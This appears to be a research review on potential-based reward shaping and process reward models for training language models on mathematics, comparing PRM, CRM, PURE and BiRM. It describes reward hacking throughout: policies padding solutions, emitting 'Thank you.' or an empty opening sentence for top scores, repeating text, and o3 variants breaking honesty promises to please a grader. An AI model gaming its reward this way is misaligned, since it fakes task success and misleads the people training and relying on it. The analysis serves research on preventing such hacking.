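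Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. The guarantee for $F$ holds even when the potential is badly wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. A poor potential may still slow learning.

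The guarantee depends on how the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, applies the telescoping sum to an attempt that starts in state $s_0$ and stops in state $s_N$. If $U$ is the total of the ordinary rewards, the total with shaping is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the policy does, so it cannot affect the choice between policies, but the final potential can. In an example based on Grześ's, one ending has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, shaping makes the second ending look better, by 1,000 to 110. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops.

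For the algebra problem, this means the last step's reward is the checked result, 1 or 0, minus the previous success estimate. The rewards then add up to 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 for any right solution and −0.85 for any wrong one, however the estimates changed in between.

For language models, the shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the ordinary reward, and the potential should stay fixed while the policy trains. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee does not apply directly if trainers update the potential together with the policy. Later theory extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but only for rewards with the right structure.

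Practical training methods also depart from the theorem's setting, and some papers acknowledge this. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, normalises its rewards across groups of attempts, so it presents the theorem as a "soundness argument" rather than a guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise uses shaping only as a model of what a good step reward should look like.

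### Does the guarantee cover CRM?

Zhang, Shan and colleagues cite the theorem to support Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which uses $\log S(t)$ as its potential. Because $S(0)$ is 1, the starting potential is zero and the step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. No step can earn a positive reward, so simply padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its total.

But in training without a verifiable reward, the ordinary reward is zero for every solution. By the theorem, shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the ordinary reward, but here all policies rank equally. If Zhang, Shan and colleagues set the final potential to zero, as Grześ requires, every solution would earn a total of zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. In this setting, the policy learns only from CRM's final potential, $\log S(T)$, which would have to be zero for the guarantee to hold.

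The policy then maximises a learned estimate of whether its answer is right, much as it would with an outcome reward model (ORM). This is a good target if $S(T)$ is accurate for everything the policy might write, but if $S(T)$ is too high for some kind of wrong solution, training will push the policy towards that kind. This argument rests on the theorem's conditions and does not show that policies trained with CRM hack their reward in practice.

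Adding a verifiable reward makes hacking less attractive but does not restore the guarantee unless the final potential is also zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and trainers add CRM's rewards, which sum to $\log S(T)$. A right solution with $S(T)$ = 0.30 earns 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, while a wrong solution with $S(T)$ = 0.95 earns −0.05, which is higher. Subtracting $\log S(T)$ from the last step's reward would fix this by making the totals 1 for the right solution and 0 for the wrong one.

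### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation* (April 2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues introduce PURE, a method that leaves the step scores unchanged but scores a solution by its worst step. They observe that people who use a process reward model (PRM) to choose among solutions often take the lowest step score, while reinforcement learning takes the sum, so the policy trains for a different goal from the one that made PRMs useful.

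In PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the lowest score, and later steps get zero. A solution whose steps all score 0.9 is worth 0.9 whether it has 5 steps or 25. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, so the usual training code can add up the results.

The PRM learned from PRM800K's human labels, so it measured correctness. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on the sum of the PRM's scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems was about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained policy. Training on the minimum score reached 49.3% without any verifiable reward, compared with 48.3% for a verifiable reward alone. But the policy began to hack the PRM at step 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that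 used only the PRM for rewards.

They describe three kinds of hacking:

- The policy planned its approach but never solved the problem. This came from summing, because planning steps scored well and solution steps risked containing errors.
- The policy put its whole solution into one very long step. This came from a way of comparing solutions that penalised those with more steps.
- The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scored such replies highly, because it reads from left to right and cannot tell that no solution will follow.

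The minimum prevents the first kind but not the third, since a reply without mathematics has no bad step. A success estimate should help here, because a finished reply that says only "Thank you." has no chance of being right. But the estimate must account for the reply being finished. If the policy could still go on to solve the problem after "Thank you.", the estimate should be high.

Cheng and colleagues' solution was to add verifiable rewards for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This raised average accuracy to 53.3%, but nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four sets, the three versions were within a point of each other on average. With the two other base models, the mixture beat a verifiable reward alone by 2.7 and 3.8 points, and those gains were spread more evenly across the sets. So checking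 answers for a small share of the problems does seem to help a lot.

Checking the final answers did not prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run with this mixture, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions. These passed the answer check because their final answers were right, and training collapsed within five updates.

Averaging the step scores instead of taking the minimum brings back risk compensation, where good steps offset a bad one. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gave the share of correct steps a weight of 40% in the reward, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps instead led the policy to merge everything into a single step. In a third case, the policy added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and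 the reward model gave the solution full marks for that problem.

### Which uses of a success estimate should help?

Rewarding the policy with the success estimate itself at every step should not help, because the policy can earn more reward by adding filler steps whenever the estimate is positive. Adding the estimate once at the end is much safer but should achieve little when an answer key exists. Gao and colleagues tried this with an outcome reward model (ORM) and got 30.57% on MATH, compared with 30.58% with the verifiable reward alone.

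Rewarding changes in the success estimate alongside a verifiable reward is safe if the potential ends at zero, but this guarantee also limits the benefit. With γ = 1, the credit for a step is the final result minus the success estimate just before it. Choosing a different step cannot change that estimate, so subtracting it makes training less noisy without changing the average update. Reaching a right answer from a position with a 20% chance of success earns 0.80, while reaching one from a 95% position earns 0.05. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already make a similar correction, so the gain should be mainly in speed, and mainly with algorithms that don't.

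*Rewarding Progress* makes the related point that rewarding changes in the policy's own chance of success gives the same update as rewarding the outcome alone. Measuring changes in the chance of success of a second policy, the prover, adds a new signal. Crediting each step only with its own change gives up the theorem's guarantee, but restating the question still earns nothing. The prover has to be chosen carefully, because one that can succeed from almost any prefix, or from almost none, doesn't help distinguish good steps from bad ones.

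Where no answer key exists, rewarding changes in the success estimate amounts to rewarding the final estimate. This should stop padding, but the policy can still exploit any kind of solution that the model overrates. The same holds for BiRM if trainers reward changes in $f$. The total reward then depends only on the final $f$, so extra steps earn nothing by themselves, but the policy can still exploit errors in either head's final score.

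Trainers can also use step rewards early and then withdraw them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that an agent trained on video editing kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell after update 30. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on the first three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone.

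## Does combining the scores reduce reward hacking?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Chen and colleagues use BiRM only to select solutions and never train a policy against it. The same is true of Wu and colleagues and of DuaShepherd, and no later work seems to have done such training as of December 2026. Xi and colleagues did train agents against AgentPRM, but it gives only one score, and their graph shows only task performance. Reward hacking appears as a gap between the reward and real performance, so a graph of performance alone can't show it.

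The indirect evidence comes from selection among large numbers of solutions and from training runs with single-score reward models.

### Accuracy as N grows

Best-of-N can over-optimise a reward model without any training. Adding candidates to a set can only raise its highest score or leave it unchanged. If the score rises while the accuracy of the chosen solutions falls, this is reward hacking as defined earlier. It is a mild form, because the policy does not change and so cannot learn to write more of the solutions that the reward model overrates.

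With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy of Chen's process reward model (PRM) fell from 60.3% at N = 128 to 58.4% at N = 512, while BiRM's rose from 62.4% to 63.4%. On Gaokao2023, however, the PRM improved too, from 45.8% to 47.3%. The full results cover nine combinations of base model and test set, and they allow a broader comparison of what happens between N = 128 and N = 512:

| Method of selection | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Average change, in points |
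|---|---|---|---|
| BiRM | 9 times | 0 times | +1.1 |
| Most common answer | 7 | 2 | +0.5 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 6 | 3 | +0.2 |
| PRM | 3 | 6 | −0.2 |
| ER-PRM | 2 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | 2 | 6 | −0.5 |

BiRM's nine rises are the best evidence that it resists over-optimisation, stronger than the single contrast on MATH-500. But the unexplained choice of β is again a concern, because if Chen and colleagues favoured values that did well at N = 512, they also favoured curves that keep rising.

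Beam search optimizes more strongly against the scores, and the pattern is similar. When the number of candidates grew from 20 to 100, the PRM's accuracy fell in four of the nine combinations, by up to 0.8 points. The ORM's accuracy fell in two, and BiRM's fell in one, by 0.1 points.

### Is the second score the reason?

Chen and colleagues attribute the declines to reward models that misclassify correct solutions as incorrect, and argue that a score based on only one direction is not enough to fully evaluate a candidate.

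The first part of this explanation seems to have the error backwards. If a reward model scored half of all right solutions near zero but never overrated a wrong one, drawing more solutions would still help, because more right solutions with high scores would turn up. Accuracy can fall only if some wrong solutions score higher than the right ones. If one solution in 500 is wrong but gets the highest score of all, the chance of drawing at least one such solution is 23% in a set of 128 and 64% in a set of 512. Xi and colleagues, whose baselines also stopped improving with more attempts, suggest such false positives as a possible cause. The declines in BiRM's tests are only a point or two, so badly overrated solutions must be rare or confined to a few problems.

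Several results also count against the second part, that a single score is the problem. The *Math-Shepherd* model has one score, and it held steady on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, at 60.3% and 60.4%. A version of BiRM whose success labels were copied outcomes instead of shares of correct rollouts fell on MATH-500 from 61.8% to 61.1% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.9% to 44.2% with Llama3.1-8B. The first of these declines is uncertain because an apparently identical Qwen2.5-7B version has a conflicting figure of 63.0%. Another version, trained on half as many questions, lost 0.7 points on Gaokao2023.

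Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) is a clearer example of how much the labels matter. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained one version without labels for the first wrong step. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, a much steeper decline than any in BiRM's tests. The version trained with those labels improved from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range. Both versions give a single score, so the labels were enough to reverse the trend without combining scores.

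Accuracy can rise with the number of candidates despite some over-optimisation, because a larger set is more likely to contain a correct solution. In CRM's test, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate grew from 73.8% with 8 candidates to 90.2% with 128, while accuracy grew by only 3.6 points. When there was a correct candidate, CRM therefore chose correctly 72% of the time with 8 candidates and 63% with 128. Some of this drop is expected even without over-optimisation, because the problems that become solvable only with 128 candidates are hard and have few correct solutions among them.

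The policy matters for the same reason. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues switched to a weaker policy, which often produced no right solution in eight tries, even the ordinary PRM improved with more candidates, from 34.0% to 38.0%. A rising curve for one reward model is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own. This doesn't undermine the comparison between BiRM and its competitors, because they all chose among solutions from the same policies.

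BiRM seems to stay more reliable than the alternatives when it has more solutions to choose from, but it is much less certain that the second score is the reason. How well it selects solutions is also weak evidence of how it would perform in training, where the policy can make a once-rare kind of solution common.

### CRM's training runs

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained policies with CRM as the reward model. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used about 57,000 mathematics problems, with no verifiable reward. The policy generated four solutions to each problem, and CRM scored every step. They repeated the training with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, which learns to rank steps.

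With the PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on test problems fell and the solutions filled with repeated text. To measure repetition, Zhang, Shan and colleagues computed the share of two-word sequences in a solution that repeat earlier ones, did the same for three-word sequences, and took the larger. Writing "the values of f" twice in a row scores 0.43, and a hundred times scores 0.99. The solutions that the PRM and PQM rewarded scored close to the maximum of 1.

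In one example, the policy had to sum the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence. It correctly found that the middle term is 9, which makes the sum 9 × 9 = 81, but wrote 9 × 99 instead. It then restarted the solution, repeated the same heading several times and ended with a string of fragments such as "Let9".

With CRM, training stayed stable and accuracy improved. These are the results after training, with verifiable rewards added in the last two rows:

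| Reward in training | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | 71.6% | 10.0% | 34.9% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| PURE | 76.0% | 26.6% | 37.7% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| Verifiable reward only | 76.2% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| PURE and verifiable reward | 82.4% | 23.3% | 43.7% |
| CRM and verifiable reward | 80.4% | 33.3% | 46.1% |

CRM's policy solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME24, compared with 3 for the PRM's and 4 for PQM's, but 30 problems is a small sample. For a policy with a true accuracy of 40%, the standard error is nine points. Adding verifiable rewards to CRM lowered its score on AIME24 from 13 problems to 10 but raised it on all five other tests, so the drop is probably noise, as is part of the original lead. CRM's lead over the PRM on MATH-500, 6.2 points or 31 problems, is more reliable.

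The accuracies for the PRM and PQM policies, 71.6% and 72.0%, are also hard to interpret. Zhang, Shan and colleagues write that both policies' accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed early in training, but these figures are too high for a collapsed policy. They probably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. The paper gives no rule for choosing checkpoints and reports no repeated runs.

### Is it the model or the form of the reward?

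CRM's step rewards are logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive, so adding extra steps cannot raise their total as it can with the ordinary PRM's positive scores. The comparison could therefore reflect the form of the reward more than anything CRM has learned.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained one policy on the logarithm of the PRM's scores, and another on CRM's probabilities without the logarithm. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

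| Reward model | Plain score | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 71.6% | 71.4% |
| CRM | 71.4% | 77.8% |

Taken at face value, the table shows that CRM needs both the model and the logarithm. The logarithm plausibly fails with a PRM because it penalizes every extra step. If a PRM gives each sound step 0.9, each step lowers the reward by 0.105, so a correct 20-step solution earns −2.1 while a one-step reply earns about −0.1. The policy's solutions did get shorter, which fits this explanation. CRM has less of this problem because it learns the product of its step probabilities as a whole.

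The result for CRM without the logarithm is less trustworthy. Giving every step a positive reward should make solutions longer, but Zhang, Shan and colleagues report that they became shorter here too. The accuracies are also identical to those for the PRM's logarithm on four of the six tests, including the three largest. Two separate training runs are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

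During training with CRM, the policy also used phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" more often, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues count as self-reflection. Accuracy also rose, so the phrases may well reflect real checking, but their count would rise just as much if the policy had learned only the style.

CRM's runs are the best evidence in this area that a learned reward can train a policy without an answer key and without obvious hacking. They do not rule out hacking later in training. PURE's training also looked stable until hacking appeared at step 270.

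The runs provide even less evidence about combining correctness and success scores, because CRM has no separate correctness score. CRM's good results support tying step rewards to the final outcome through a single probability, but they give no reason to expect the same benefit from BiRM's sum.

### Two reward models that failed in opposite ways

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is more relevant to combining the scores. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a reward model's score as the only reward. One run used a model that estimates the chance of success, and the other used Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter PRM, which looks for the first error.

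| | Success model (Skywork, 1.5B) | Correctness model (Qwen, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a whole solution | Last step's score | Lowest step score |
| Reward reached in training | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 1.0, within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | 3% to 4% at its peak | 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One sentence with no mathematics |

The sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It contains no error for the correctness model to penalise. The "Thank you." replies in PURE exploited the same weakness.

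To find out what the success model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain from training, or 43%. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. Some of it may come from solutions whose content is more like that of successful ones but still wrong.

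The problems were far too hard for this policy. Its 3.3% accuracy on the 30 AIME problems amounts to one right answer, so it had almost no right solutions to learn from, and exploiting the reward model was the only easy way to increase its reward. The experiment shows that both scores can rise without any gain in reasoning, but not how fast this would happen on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

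The experiment also doesn't show that the difference comes entirely from what the two models measure. The models differ in size and training data, and Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for one and the lowest step's score for the other. Still, each model failed in a way we would expect from its type of score. A correctness score need not penalise a reply that attempts nothing, and a success estimate can be too high for a solution that merely resembles successful ones.

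These small policies drifted towards whatever text scored well, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they represented a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training did act on beliefs about their grader. A late version broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewards honesty.

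### Could a combination prevent both failures?

Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining reward models with complementary strengths, but they did not test any combination. The idea is plausible because each score should offset the other's worst mistake. The score for the chance of reaching the goal should be low for the empty sentence, which cannot be right as a finished reply, and the score for past steps should be low for the elaborate solutions, which contain errors.

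Whether this helps depends on how the scores are combined. The invented scores below add a third reply, a genuine attempt with one doubtful step:

| Reply | Correctness score | Success estimate | Sum, β = 1 | Sum, β = 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sentence | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| Elaborate, flawed solution | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 0.04 |
| Genuine attempt | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.13 |

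With β = 1, the sum ranks the empty sentence first, and with β = 3 it ranks the flawed solution first. No value of β puts the genuine attempt first, because it beats the empty sentence only if β is above about 2.2 and the flawed solution only if β is below 0.75. A policy trained on the sum can earn a high reward by inflating only the score that is easier to exploit. The product ranks the genuine attempt first because a high product requires both scores to be reasonably high.

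Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in their survey that reward hacking arises because a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. Scoring correctness and the chance of success separately avoids some of this compression, but adding the two scores brings it back. With β = 1, a solution with a correctness score of 0.17 and a success estimate of 0.85 gets a combined score of 1.02, the same as the empty sentence.

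Results from other summed rewards are similar. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that earned separate rewards for right answers and for desirable behaviour. By step 1,302, the total was still rising while accuracy fell, because the model could collect the behaviour rewards without solving the problem. The guide argues that changing the weights would only create a different loophole, and recommends giving the behaviour rewards only when the answer is right. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* combined the process and outcome rewards with a fixed weight. The video-editing agent may have used so many of its limited turns on behaviour that the process reward favoured that it had too few left to finish the task.

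*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. This is a good objection to adding scores, but it applies less to multiplying scores between 0 and 1. An extra factor can't raise the product, so a reply with one low score gets a low reward however high the other score is. But the extra factor can wrongly lower the reward for a good solution.

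Multiplying the two scores still does not guarantee protection against reward hacking. Suppose that 2% of a policy's wrong solutions get a high correctness score, 2% get a high success estimate, and these errors are independent. Then only 0.04% get both. Among 128 wrong solutions, the chance that at least one scores high on a given measure is 92%, but the chance that at least one scores high on both is only 5%. That is a large improvement for Best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, it may only delay the problem, because once the policy happens to write a wrong solution that scores high on both, training makes similar solutions more common.

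The two scores are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because BiRM and DuaShepherd each compute both scores from one shared network. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between the two scores on wrong solutions, which is encouraging. But those solutions came from a policy that had never been trained to maximize the scores, and such training would push it towards cases where both scores are wrong. Using two separate networks trained on different data should make it harder for a policy to exploit both scores at once, but would require more computation.

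As with the "Thank you." replies, the success estimate would have to reflect that the reply has ended. If the model treats the empty sentence as the start of a solution to an easy problem, both scores are high, and so is their product.

Another option is to use only one score and keep retraining the reward model. In each round of training, Choudhury collects new attempts by the latest agent and retrains the reward model on their actual results before updating the agent. If the agent has begun to exploit an action, examples of that action enter the training data with their real outcomes, and its score should fall. Unlike adding or multiplying two scores, this updates the reward model as the agent changes, but it requires a way to check results throughout training.

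A direct test of the combination would be fairly simple. Researchers could train the same starting policy four times on problems it sometimes solves, using the correctness score alone, the success estimate alone, their sum, and their product, and calculate the total reward the same way each time. They would also need a fifth run that multiplies correctness scores from two separately trained models, to check whether any second score would help as much. For every run, they would need to report accuracy on unseen problems alongside the reward, because the reward can be high even when the policy writes only an opening sentence.
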